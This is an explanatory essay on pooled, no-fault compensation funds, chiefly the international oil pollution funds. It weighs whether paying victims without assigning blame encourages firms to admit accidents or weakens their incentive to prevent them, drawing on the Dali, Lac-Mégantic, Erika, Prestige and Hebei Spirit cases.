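# Pooled compensation funds: paying victims without assigning blame, and the effect on reporting and prevention

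## What a compensation fund does, and the argument for it

A pooled compensation fund pays the victims of an accident with money that many parties have contributed or promised to contribute, whichever one of them caused the harm. Some funds pay even when nobody knows who caused it. Two well-known examples are the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which are financed by companies that receive oil by sea, and the industry layer of the US Price-Anderson Act, which makes the owners of nuclear power plants share the bill for a large accident at any one of them. Several proposals would create similar funds for catastrophes caused by AI. The main purpose is to pay victims without waiting for a court to decide who was to blame. Supporters also claim that a firm has less reason to hide an accident if it does not face the whole bill alone, though critics answer that it also has less reason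 to prevent one.

### A bridge in Baltimore

As it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power twice within four minutes and hit a column of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six construction workers died. The US Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* puts the economic loss at $5 billion or more.

The parties still dispute the cause. Federal accident investigators traced the first blackout to one loose signal wire and partly blamed the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The shipbuilder blames the operators, saying they replaced the automatic fuel pumps after delivery with a flushing pump that had no backup (Schuler, *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision*,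 2026). That pump could not restart itself after a blackout, and prosecutors say this is why the ship lost power again.

Five of the six families settled only in the last days before a trial due to open in June 2026, more than two years after the collapse, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims’ Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

The ship's owner and its manager, Synergy Marine, had good financial reasons to admit nothing. They had asked the court to cap their total liability under an 1851 law at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. Maryland alone eventually got $2.25 billion from them, about fifty times as much. According to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026), lawyers for Baltimore argue that a criminal conviction would "conclusively demonstrate" that the companies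 have no right to the cap. If the lawyers are right, the companies could have lost both the case and the cap by confessing early.

Prosecutors have charged two Synergy companies and a shore-based superintendent with failing to report a known hazard and misleading investigators. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026) reports that the companies pleaded not guilty, and AP (2026) gives October 2027 as the trial date. The ship's chief engineer has made a deal under which prosecutors suspend his case while he keeps to its terms. He admitted in the deal that he knew the fuel arrangement was dangerous and did not tell the Coast Guard. According to Schuler, the engineer also admitted that the superintendent told him to send the ship's charterer a "convincing" email about fuel consumption, to avoid drawing attention to the pump.

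### Who has to pay, and how much

Two legal rules can apply to cases like this. Under negligence, a party that causes harm pays only if it took less care than the courts require, while under strict liability, a named party pays for the harm it caused even if it was not careless. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

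Shavell, an economist who studies law, models a firm's incentive to take care. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Under strict liability the firm pays for both the care and the harm, so a firm that minimizes its own expected costs chooses the amount of care that is best for society.

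Liability gives a firm a weaker incentive to take care when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. The firm weighs the cost of care against the loss of its assets instead of the full harm, h, so it takes less care. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

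It also fails because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the cost. If an insurer can see how careful a firm is, it can charge a premium of p(x)h, and the firm still faces the right sum. If the insurer cannot see this, a fully insured firm would ignore the harm when deciding how much care to take. The usual remedy is partial cover, which leaves the firm with some of the loss. If the firm must pay the first part of the loss before anyone else pays, that part is called its retention.

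A railway accident in Quebec shows what being judgment-proof means for victims. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The railway did not have enough insurance for the hundreds of millions of dollars in claims and filed for bankruptcy, as the National Observer (2015) reported. Roughly 25 companies then agreed to contribute to a settlement fund, which came to C$460 million. Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau is pleased with Lac-Mégantic settlement fund* (2015) announced the first payments for January 2016, two and a half years after the fire. Contributors received immunity from civil suits in return, according to Railway Age's *Transport Canada’s “classified” Lac-Mégantic payment*, and the government, which also paid, said it was not admitting liability. The settlement was in effect a compensation pool, but lawyers had to negotiate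 it after the accident, during the bankruptcy.

Canada has since set up a permanent fund for rail accidents involving crude oil. According to Transport Canada's *Ship and Rail Compensation Canada*, railways must carry between $25 million and $1 billion of insurance, depending on risk, and when that runs out, the fund pays with money from crude oil shippers. Ship and Rail Compensation Canada, which runs the fund, says in *About the Rail fund* that claimants do not need a lawyer or a court.

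Each payer in such a scheme covers a layer, meaning the losses between a lower and an upper amount. The railway's insurance is the bottom layer, and the fund is the layer above it. Price-Anderson has the same structure, with $500 million of insurance per site as the bottom layer, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A liability limit is the most that a liable party can be made to pay for one incident. A low limit is much easier to defend when another layer covers the remaining losses. The owners of the *Dali* wanted a limit below one percent of the estimated loss, with no fund above it.

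Treaties often state their limits in special drawing rights (SDRs) so that the amounts do not depend on any one country's currency. The SDR is a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund created in 1969 (CEPR, *UN Calls on IMF to Create SDR Playbook*, 2025). The IMF (2026) calculates its value each working day from a basket of five currencies (the dollar, euro, yen, pound and renminbi). One SDR was worth about $1.34 on 3 December 2026 (IMF, *Currency units per SDR for December 2026*, 2026). At that rate, the two ceilings in the oil treaties, SDR 203 million and SDR 750 million, are about $271 million and $1.0 billion.

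### What "no-fault" can mean

A no-fault payment is compensation that requires proof of a loss and its cause, but not proof that anyone was careless. This definition is broad, and people use "no-fault" for at least three different arrangements.

"No-fault" compensation often means that a named party pays even though it was not careless, which is strict liability. The owner of a tanker that spills oil is liable even if the ship had no defect and the crew made no mistake, though normally only up to a limit that depends on the ship's tonnage, as the IOPC Funds' *Organisation Overview* (2022) explains. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, recommended this approach for hazardous activities in general. Its *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* call on states to make the operator liable without proof of fault, to require insurance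 or other security, and "in appropriate cases" to set up industry-wide funds.

Paying without assigning blame sometimes means that a fund pays even though nobody has identified the culprit. In February 2021, oil washed up along the coast of Israel, and investigators could not find the ship it came from. With no shipowner to pay first, the IOPC Funds undertook to compensate the losses from the outset. The oil had to come from a type of ship the treaty covers, and the IOPC Funds told their director to keep looking for the ship responsible.

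At its most radical, "without assigning blame" means that nobody is responsible. New Zealand comes closest to this. Its public accident scheme covers injuries regardless of who caused them, and in exchange injured people give up the right to sue over them. A court there described this as a social contract that spreads the cost across the community wherever fault may lie (Mondaq, *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*). Victims can still sometimes sue for exemplary damages, which punish blatant and reckless behaviour (Community Law, *Overview of the ACC scheme*).

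Most real schemes make a named party pay, however careful it was. Some also compensate victims, within limits, when the responsible party is unknown. Hardly any scheme frees everyone from liability. This matters for the claim that such funds encourage candour, because a firm that hears "no-fault" and admits to an accident may still face action from the prosecutor, the regulator and perhaps the fund itself.

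### The argument in four steps

A fund is attractive because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. Shavell cites estimates suggesting that they use up a dollar or more in costs for every dollar a victim receives. He concludes that if nobody needed an incentive to be careful, it would be best to drop liability and rely on insurance. The case for suing therefore rests largely on prevention, so anyone who proposes replacing part of the liability system with a fund has to explain how that would affect prevention.

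One argument for a compensation fund is that it encourages candour. Julie Fitzjohn and colleagues argue in *New Zealand's no-fault approach to medical injury cases* that a no-fault system can avoid the punitive climate that "chills openness" in countries where patients sue, and can therefore help doctors learn from their errors. Applied to a pooled fund, this argument has four steps, all of which must hold.

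1. Fear of paying delays admission, or prevents it. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine. Fear of legal liability is among the barriers to telling patients about harm in the systematic review *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, and some staff worried that even an apology would count as an admission. In a regional Italian survey cited in *Medical error disclosure*, up to 31% of health-care providers said that they do not report errors because of liability concerns. The main objection is that money may not be what keeps people quiet: Gallagher, Waterman and Garbutt (2006), in *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, found that doctors who thought a lawsuit likelier were no less supportive of disclosure. That is a finding about attitudes, though, and attitudes come cheap. In the same survey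 98% endorsed disclosing serious errors, and Gallagher and colleagues report that 58% had ever done it (some of the rest may have had none to disclose).

2. A pool lowers what the admitting party pays. Suppose twenty firms share losses equally above a retention of $10 million, and one of them causes $100 million of harm. It pays the first $10 million and a twentieth of the remaining $90 million, so $14.5 million in all. But compensation is only one part of the cost of admission, which also takes in penalties, prosecution, the firm's licence and its reputation, and a pool need not reduce any of those. The Synergy companies have settled with Maryland and still face a criminal trial. The saving also shrinks for a firm that could never have paid the whole $100 million. If its assets are $12 million, it loses everything with or without the pool, and only the victims are better off.

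3. When that cost falls, firms admit more incidents, or admit them sooner. Here the difficulty is that making an admission cheaper does not give anyone a reason to make it. New Zealand's hospital doctors already worked under no-fault compensation when Farzad Soleimani studied them. They were very likely to report major mistakes, but rather less likely to put minor ones through the hospital's own reporting system, according to a 2006 account on the news site Scoop. Denmark does better, and it does more than remove a threat. It makes reporting mandatory and protects the doctors who report, and half of all reports there come from doctors, against 10% at most at the best Australian sites, according to *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events*. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the duty from that of the protection.

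4. The loss in prevention is smaller than the gain from candour, or other measures can make it good. The trouble is that the $85.5 million the pool takes off the price of admitting the accident also comes off the price of having it. For the step to hold, early admissions must prevent or contain enough harm to outweigh the extra accidents, or someone other than the courts must keep the firms careful. The pool could do that itself by charging careless members more, provided it can tell which they are. Shavell thinks this fairly easy where an insurer only has to check that a safety device is in place, and much harder where the risk lies in how people behave, for instance in how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

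## Paying without proof of fault: the oil pollution funds

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard, and the oil fouled beaches in England and France. The ship flew the Liberian flag and BP had chartered it. No treaty settled which of the companies involved owed the coastal states anything.

Governments then negotiated two treaties through what is now the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The 1969 treaty made the shipowner liable up to a limit. The 1971 treaty set up a fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, to compensate victims beyond what the owner had to pay. According to the preamble, reprinted in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage*, the cost "should not exclusively be borne by the shipping industry". Governments rewrote both treaties in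 1992 and added another fund in 2003, making three layers of compensation.

The main fund, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, and 34 of them also belong to the newer Supplementary Fund, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The United States is only an observer, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. Since 1978 the funds have paid £823 million in compensation over more than 150 incidents, roughly half of what Maryland got from the *Dali*'s owner and manager for one bridge. The total includes £331 million from a predecessor that has since closed.

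The treaties cover only persistent oil from tankers. Crude, heavy fuel oil and lubricating oil count as persistent, while petrol and kerosene do not.

### The shipowner's layer

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes the registered owner of a tanker strictly liable for the pollution it causes. The owner escapes only by proving one of three things:

- War or an exceptional natural disaster caused the damage.
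- Someone else caused all of it on purpose.
- A government caused all of it by neglecting lights or other navigational aids.

In return for this near-certain liability, the convention protects almost everyone else from claims. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager or the salvors, unless they meant to cause the damage or knew it was likely and went ahead anyway. A tanker's manager in the position of Synergy Marine would normally be protected too.

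The owner's liability limit depends on the ship's gross tonnage, which is a measure of volume. The limit is SDR 4.51 million for ships of up to 5,000 tons, plus SDR 631 for each additional ton, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million at about 140,000 tons. The owner loses the limit only if someone proves that the damage resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, committed either with intent to cause such damage or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. A tanker owner can therefore admit to ordinary carelessness and still keep the limit, which the owners of the *Dali* could not count on.

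A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit and carry a certificate to prove it. Member states must enforce this on every such ship that enters their ports, whatever its flag, though some tankers sail without valid cover. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can limit its payment even when the owner has lost the right to do so, and can refuse to pay if the damage resulted from the owner's wilful misconduct.

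### The 1992 Fund

The 1992 Fund pays victims who cannot get full compensation from the owner. This may be because the damage exceeds the owner's limit, because the owner cannot pay and has too little insurance to make up the difference, or because the owner is not liable under one of the exceptions.

The Fund has fewer exceptions than the shipowner. If a hurricane, a saboteur or a broken lighthouse causes a spill, the owner owes nothing and the Fund pays from the start. The Fund owes nothing if it proves that the damage resulted from war or that the oil came from a warship or another state vessel on non-commercial service, or if the claimant cannot prove that a ship was involved. It can also reduce or refuse payment to a claimant who caused the damage deliberately or negligently, except for the cost of preventive measures.

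The ceiling is SDR 203 million per incident, including whatever the owner has paid. It would rise to SDR 300.74 million if three member states together received at least 600 million tonnes of contributing oil in a year. India, Japan and South Korea together received 528 million tonnes in 2024, so the lower ceiling applies.

A spill off Oman shows how much can depend on the war exception. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a sanctioned tanker carrying an estimated 800,000 barrels of Russian oil, reported difficulties off Yemen on 8 June 2026 after what maritime sources believed was an explosion. It ran aground on 30 June. By mid-August the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, and nobody had claimed responsibility for an attack, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). gCaptain's *Oil Spill From Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Could Rival Exxon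 Valdez* (2026) reported that the oil had by then spread almost unchecked for weeks. Sellers's *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (2026) reported that the owners had gone quiet, no insurer had funded a clean-up, and Oman was covering most of the cost.

Oman is a member of the 1992 Fund, so this looks like the sort of case the Fund exists for. But according to the blogger Karat (2026), in *Nobody's Oil*, a spokesperson told Reuters in August that the Funds would not get involved because of the "act of war" exception. If that is still their position, it seems open to challenge. The convention puts the burden of proof on the Fund, and an unexplained blast three weeks before the grounding is fairly weak evidence that the pollution resulted from war.

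### The Supplementary Fund

The Supplementary Fund raises the total available for one incident to SDR 750 million, including what the owner and the 1992 Fund pay. It pays when the 1992 Fund's member states decide that claims exceed, or may exceed, the SDR 203 million ceiling, so that victims would get only part of what they are owed. It covers only claims that the 1992 Fund or a court has already accepted, so in effect the 1992 Fund's exceptions also apply to it.

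The Supplementary Fund also withholds compensation when a member state has not filed its annual reports of how much oil its companies have received, because the bills depend on those figures. It pays nothing for damage in that state until the state has filed its reports for all the years before the spill. If the state still has not filed a year after a formal warning, the refusal becomes permanent for that incident.

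Membership of the Supplementary Fund is optional. Most members are European, and the others include Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. India, Singapore and the Philippines have not joined. No spill has yet been large enough to involve the fund, so it is untested in practice.

### A spill that costs SDR 300 million

Suppose a tanker of 50,000 gross tons causes SDR 300 million of damage (about $402 million) in a state that belongs to all three layers, and no exception applies.

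- **The owner** pays 4.51 million plus 631 for each of the 45,000 tons above 5,000. That is 4,510,000 + 28,395,000 = SDR 32,905,000, or 11% of the damage.
- **The 1992 Fund** pays the difference between that and its ceiling: 203,000,000 − 32,905,000 = SDR 170,095,000, or 57%.
- **The Supplementary Fund** pays what is left: 300,000,000 − 203,000,000 = SDR 97,000,000, or 32%.

The owner's insurer would normally pay the owner's share. Shipowners have also voluntarily agreed to reimburse the funds for some of the compensation the funds pay.

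Under the treaties alone, the owner would pay the same SDR 32.9 million whether the damage was SDR 100 million or SDR 700 million. A tanker owner pays only the bottom layer, because a different group of companies contributes to the funds. In the pool of twenty firms described earlier, by contrast, the firm that caused the accident also paid a twentieth of everything above its retention.

### Who pays the levy

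Those contributors are companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the oil may come from abroad, from another port in the same country or from an offshore rig, and it counts each time a company takes it ashore from a ship, even if the company then loads it onto another ship.

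The rate per tonne is the total levy divided by all the contributing oil that companies in member states received in the relevant year. A General Fund covers administration and roughly the first SDR 4 million of each incident. If an incident costs more, the member states open a separate account for it and raise money as claims come in. This part of the levy is a retrospective premium, which members owe only after an accident.

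For a large incident, each company's share depends on how much oil it imported in the year before the spill. A company therefore cannot reduce its share by importing less after the accident, and companies in states that join later owe nothing for that spill.

The levy per tonne of oil is small. After the tanker *Marine Honour* spilled fuel oil in Singapore in June 2024, member states levied £30 million, due by March 2025. This came to about 2 pence per tonne, so a company that had received 10 million tonnes owed about £199,000. The total varies from year to year, though. Levies due on that date added up to £63 million, while there was no levy for 2020. If a levy turns out to be too high, the Fund returns the surplus, as it did with £7.3 million left over from the *Hebei Spirit* spill.

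In the SDR 300 million example, the 1992 Fund's part would cost contributors about SDR 0.12 per tonne, based on oil receipts for 2024. The Supplementary Fund's part would cost its smaller group of contributors another SDR 0.11 per tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes in a state that belongs to both funds would owe roughly SDR 2.3 million, or $3.1 million, before any reimbursement by shipowners.

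The levy is a flat contribution, meaning it does not vary with how safe the payer is. A refinery that charters only new, well-inspected tankers pays the same rate as one that takes the cheapest ship. A company that accounts for 10 million of the worldwide total of 1,425 million tonnes bears 0.7% of what the 1992 Fund pays for any spill, whether the cargo was its own or a competitor's, so the levy alone gives it hardly any reason to pick a safer ship.

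The cost is also shared unequally between countries. Companies in India received 17% of contributing oil in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each. In 38 member territories, nobody received enough oil to owe anything to the 1992 Fund. These include Oman, Trinidad and Tobago, and Russia, where two tankers caused spills in 2024. The Supplementary Fund, by contrast, treats every member state as having received at least a million tonnes, and the state itself pays for any shortfall.

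The system depends on each state reporting its companies' oil honestly, but at the end of 2025, 30 members had reports missing, including the Dominican Republic, which had 26 years of reports outstanding. The 1992 Fund's main sanction falls on governments. If a state is two or more years behind with its reports, or has contributors that far behind with their payments, the Fund assesses claims from its public authorities but withholds payment until the arrears are cleared. Fishermen and hotel owners there still get paid. Since 2023 the director has also been able to issue invoices based on estimates. The IOPC Funds say that 98% of contributions are paid.

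### From claim to payment

Anyone who suffers oil damage in a member state can claim, including companies, local councils and the state itself. The IOPC Funds divide claims into five categories: clean-up and prevention, damage to property, losses in fishing and fish farming, losses in tourism, and restoring the environment. They pay for reasonable restoration work but not for the value of the wildlife killed. They also pay for preventive work when no oil escapes, provided the threat of a spill was grave and imminent.

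Claimants must show, with accounts or other suitable evidence, that oil from a tanker caused their loss and how large the loss was. After a big spill, the Fund and the ship's insurer often open a joint local office to collect claims, and they jointly hire experts to assess them. A committee of 15 member states decides policy questions and approves settlements. A claimant who disagrees can go to court in the country where the damage happened, but most claims settle out of court.

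The *Princess Empress*, a tanker of 508 gross tons, caused an oil spill in the Philippines in February 2023. By the end of 2025, the local claims office had registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. Of these, 36,873 had led to a payment and 3,503 had been unsuccessful. For a ship that small, the owner's liability is limited to SDR 4.51 million (about $6 million), so most of the money had to come from elsewhere.

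The table shows the end-of-2025 status of the incidents that the IOPC Funds reported on in most detail. The dollar figures are rough conversions.

| Incident | Claims received | Paid by the 1992 Fund |
|---|---|---|
| *Bow Jubail*, Rotterdam, June 2018 | 44, for about €31 million | €11.9 million ($14 million) |
| *Princess Empress*, Philippines, February 2023 | 40,842, for 4.02 billion pesos | 2.42 billion pesos ($41 million) |
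| *Gulfstream*, Tobago, February 2024 | 357, for $48.5 million | TT$44.0 million ($6.5 million) |
| *Marine Honour*, Singapore, June 2024 | 592, for about S$73 million | S$30.4 million ($24 million) |
| *Terranova*, Philippines, July 2024 | 41,516 | 17.0 million pesos ($0.3 million) |

As of 25 February 2026, nobody had reported another incident likely to involve the 1992 Fund (IOPC Funds, 2026). The Oman spill happened four months later.

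No-fault payment can be slow. After the *Terranova* sank in Manila Bay, the Fund sent fisheries experts to study how people there fished and how the market had changed, to estimate losses across tens of thousands of claims. It expected to start distributing compensation in early 2026, about eighteen months after the spill. Claimants in Rotterdam have waited much longer. By the end of 2025, experts had assessed 20 of the 44 claims there and had not started on some of the largest, from the Dutch state and the port authority.

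Claimants lose their right to compensation unless they bring a court action, or formally notify the Fund of a case against the owner, within three years of the damage. They also cannot sue more than six years after the incident. The three-year deadline for the *Princess Empress* was 28 February 2026. Some of the biggest claims had still not been filed in September 2025, so the director travelled to the Philippines to urge people to file.

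### When the money runs short

If accepted claims exceed the ceiling, the Fund pays every claimant the same percentage of their accepted claim, equal to the ceiling divided by the total of accepted claims. But the Fund has to start paying before it knows that total. If it paid the early claims in full and many more arrived later, too little would be left for the later ones. So it pays a provisional percentage and tops up the payments later if it can.

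The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, when the compensation ceiling was SDR 135 million. Nearly three years later, in October 2002, the Fund was still holding payments at 80% while claimants pursued their cases in court, according to MarineLink's *IOPCF Issues Update* (2002). A hotel owner with an accepted loss of €10,000 would have received €8,000, with no certainty about the rest. At meetings that month, the member states approved a settlement that paid every claim from another tanker spill, the *Nakhodka*, in full.

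Governments created the Supplementary Fund largely to deal with this, according to the preamble to its treaty. In the SDR 300 million example, victims in a state that had joined only the 1992 Fund would share SDR 203 million, and each would get about 68% of their loss. With the Supplementary Fund, they would get all of it. If the damage were SDR 1 billion, they would get 20% with the 1992 Fund alone and 75% with the Supplementary Fund.

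### Spills from ships that nobody identifies

When nobody can identify the ship, a claimant on the 1992 Fund must still prove that the damage came from an incident involving one or more ships.

"Ship" here means a seagoing vessel built or adapted to carry oil in bulk as cargo, so the claimant has to rule out a pipeline, a leak on land and an ordinary cargo ship that lost some of its fuel. The type of oil presumably matters a good deal. Crude oil on a beach suggests a tanker, because ships seldom burn crude in their engines, while heavy fuel oil could have come from almost any large vessel.

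The Israeli spill of 2021 met this test, so the IOPC Funds charged their ordinary levy. Oil companies in other member states received bills for £4 million due in March 2022 and another £3 million due a year later, for a spill that nobody had admitted causing. The Funds still listed the incident as open at the end of 2025.

Even when the vessel that caused a spill is known, parties can argue for years over whether it was a "ship". The *Bow Jubail* was built to carry either oil or chemicals, and it spilled its own fuel when it hit a jetty in Rotterdam. A vessel of that type counts as a ship only while it is carrying oil in bulk, or on a later voyage unless someone proves that no residue of the oil remains on board. In March 2023, almost five years after the spill, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands confirmed that the *Bow Jubail* qualified, according to a note by the IOPC Funds (2026). If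 the court had ruled otherwise, the spill would have fallen under a separate treaty on ships' fuel, which has no compensation fund.

The *Gulfstream* was an intermediate case, a known vessel with an unknown owner. The barge, built in 1974, capsized under tow off Tobago in February 2024 (IOPC Funds, 2026). Investigators have not established who owned it, partly because the documents given to the ship registry were unverified. It had no insurer. Angolan authorities later arrested the tug, but it escaped in November 2024 and has not been caught. The 1992 Fund has been paying claims anyway, with no contribution from an owner.

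The oil funds can pay victims even when nobody admits anything, which is a real achievement. But it also means that these payments are weak evidence that pooling encourages candour. An owner who comes forward becomes liable at once for the whole bottom layer of compensation, without any proof of fault, while one who stays hidden pays nothing. The difference may be modest for an insured owner, since the insurer pays most of it. The *Gulfstream* was uninsured, so admitting ownership could cost its owner up to SDR 4.51 million.

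## What a spill still costs those who caused it

A tanker owner knows in advance roughly how much compensation a spill could cost them, because they owe only the bottom layer, which an insurer normally pays. To that extent, step 2 of the argument for candour holds. But an owner who admits a spill may also lose the liability limit, face a claim from the Fund and lose future business. The officers on board may go to prison, which no fund can prevent.

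### Three prosecutions

The *Erika* spilled nearly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil off Brittany in December 1999. The 1992 Fund and the owner's insurer paid claimants about €130 million, but French prosecutors still pursued a criminal case. In January 2008 a Paris court convicted the owner's representative and the ship's manager, along with the oil company Total, whose group had chartered the ship, and RINA, the classification society that had certified it as seaworthy. The court fined each man €75,000 and each company €375,000, and awarded about €192 million in damages. An appeal court raised the damages to about €200 million, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

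Total could easily afford the fine, but the damages mattered more. The treaty normally protects a charterer from damages, but the highest court held that Total had been reckless and could not use that protection. The damages also covered harm to nature itself, which the Fund does not pay for, so even claimants with access to a working fund could gain from proving blame.

The *Prestige* sank off Galicia in November 2002, after the Spanish authorities ordered the damaged ship away from the coast. It spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. The treaties in force at the time provided at most about €172 million, and the Fund at first paid claimants only 15% of their losses. Spain held the captain, Apostolos Mangouras, in prison for 83 days and set bail at €3 million. A court in A Coruña acquitted him of an environmental crime in 2013, along with the chief engineer and the official in charge of merchant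 shipping. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted Mangouras, sentenced him to two years, and held that the owner had lost the right to limit its liability. Spanish courts later set the damages at more than €1.5 billion, and the owner's insurer fought enforcement in England.

The *Hebei Spirit* was at anchor off South Korea in December 2007 when a drifting Samsung crane barge hit it, spilling about 10,900 tonnes of crude. The treaties provided about 322 billion won in compensation, including the tanker owner's liability limit of about 187 billion. A court acquitted the tanker's captain and chief officer, but an appeal court jailed them for 18 and 8 months. In April 2009 the Supreme Court overturned the prison sentences but left fines for pollution in place. The two men got home about a year and a half after the collision. Korean courts also convicted tug masters on the Samsung side.

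Samsung Heavy Industries persuaded a court to cap its liability at about 5.6 billion won. In 2013, under pressure from years of public protest, it agreed to provide about 360 billion won for the affected region, over sixty times the cap.

These are extreme cases, and a small spill in a harbour is presumably much less likely to put anyone in prison. Still, they count against step 2 where it matters most, because the captain is often the first person who has to decide whether to call the coastguard. He does not pay the compensation anyway, so a fund that cuts the owner's bill by a hundred million dollars leaves the captain's own risk unchanged.

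The owner can also lose business, because oil companies commonly stop hiring a tanker after a serious accident until they have reviewed what happened. During that time the owner must still pay the crew and any loan on the ship, and liability insurance does not normally cover the lost income.

Prosecution can also delay compensation. After the *Agia Zoni II* spill near Piraeus in 2017, prosecutors indicted a clean-up contractor that was claiming payment. According to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025), a Greek appeal court suspended the contractor's claims until the criminal court decides whether the contractor is guilty.

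### When the Fund tries to get its money back

Recourse is the Fund's right to recover its payments from whoever was responsible. In oil cases this right is narrow. The Fund cannot make an owner pay more than the liability limit unless the owner has lost the right to limit liability, and the treaty protects the crew, the manager and the charterer on similar terms. That leaves owners who never paid their own share of the compensation, other ships involved in a collision, and outside firms such as classification societies.

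The longest-running attempt is against the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had classed the *Prestige*. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. The 1992 Fund sued ABS in Bordeaux on 30 October 2012, but a court there ruled that it had sued too late. The Fund and the French government have appealed, and the dispute over the deadline was still unresolved at the end of 2025. The Fund argues that French law allows ten years from 13 November 2002, which would mean it sued two weeks before the deadline.

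The Fund has a claim in Oman against the owner and insurer of the *Nesa R3*, which sank there in 2013. Neither has assets, so the Fund considered dropping the case, but its lawyers advised that even withdrawing would require serving notice on them and holding a hearing. The Fund has a solvent defendant in Singapore, where the dredger *Vox Maxima* hit the *Marine Honour*. But the dredger's owner and insurer have set up a limitation fund, a capped sum from which all claimants must be paid, and the Fund is claiming against that.

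Recourse therefore probably adds little to what an ordinary insured owner loses by admitting a spill, and for the same reason it does little to make anyone more careful.

### What shipowners agreed to pay back

Shipowners repay some of the funds' spending under two voluntary agreements from 2006. The Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) applies to spending by the 1992 Fund, and the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA) applies to spending by the Supplementary Fund.

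The oil industry wanted something like this because the Supplementary Fund had upset the balance of costs between oil and shipping. Only cargo receivers finance the fund, so they would have paid more for every very large spill, while shipowners paid nothing extra. The two industries had split the cost of past claims fairly evenly. Steamship Mutual, which insures shipowners, called that result "equitable" but warned that it might not last.

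In October 2005, governments dropped the idea of rewriting the treaties to raise the owners' limits. OCIMF's *Annual Report 2006* (2006) describes how the oil companies' marine forum then worked with the shipowners' insurers on the two agreements. The offer benefited shipowners by avoiding a new treaty. Steamship Mutual reported that some states backing it saw it as a way to halt revision.

The terms now in force apply to incidents since 20 February 2017, and appear in the *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) 2006 (as amended 2017)* (2017), which is published together with TOPIA:

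- Under STOPIA, the owner of a tanker of up to 29,548 tons repays the 1992 Fund until the owner's total contribution reaches SDR 20 million (about $27 million). The tonnage is no accident: it is the size at which the treaty limit itself comes to SDR 20 million.
- Under TOPIA, the owner of a tanker of any size repays half of what the Supplementary Fund spends.

STOPIA can more than quadruple the treaty limit for a ship as small as the *Trident Star*. The 3,177-ton tanker spilled fuel oil at a Malaysian port in August 2016 and disrupted the container terminal next door for about three weeks. Its owner was a party to STOPIA, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*.

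The tanker in the SDR 300 million example is 50,000 tons, too large for STOPIA, so only TOPIA applies. The owner's side pays SDR 32.9 million under the treaty, then repays half of the Supplementary Fund's SDR 97 million, or SDR 48.5 million. This brings the owner's side's total to SDR 81.4 million and raises its share of the damage from 11% to 27%. The table shows the same ship causing different amounts of damage.

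| Damage (SDR) | Owner's side pays under the treaties alone | Owner's side pays with TOPIA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32.9 million (33%) | 32.9 million (33%) |
| 203 million | 32.9 million (16%) | 32.9 million (16%) |
| 300 million | 32.9 million (11%) | 81.4 million (27%) |
| 750 million | 32.9 million (4%) | 306.4 million (41%) |

Between SDR 32.9 million and SDR 203 million, extra damage costs the owner's side nothing. Above SDR 203 million, the owner's side pays half of every additional SDR. The incentive to avoid the very worst spills is weaker than that share suggests, because "the owner's side" is mostly other shipowners. To qualify for TOPIA, a ship must normally belong to the reinsurance pool of the International Group, the association of mutual insurers that covers about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. The repayment therefore moves money from one industry's pool to another's,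 and the owner of the ship that caused the spill may bear relatively little of it. No repayment has ever been made under TOPIA, since the Supplementary Fund has never had to pay compensation.

The agreements have other gaps. Owners repay nothing when the treaty excuses them from liability, or when paying would expose them or their insurer to sanctions. TOPIA also excludes spills caused by terrorism unless the owner has insurance that covers them. Because these are contracts between shipowners, the International Group can amend them on three months' notice without the Fund's consent.

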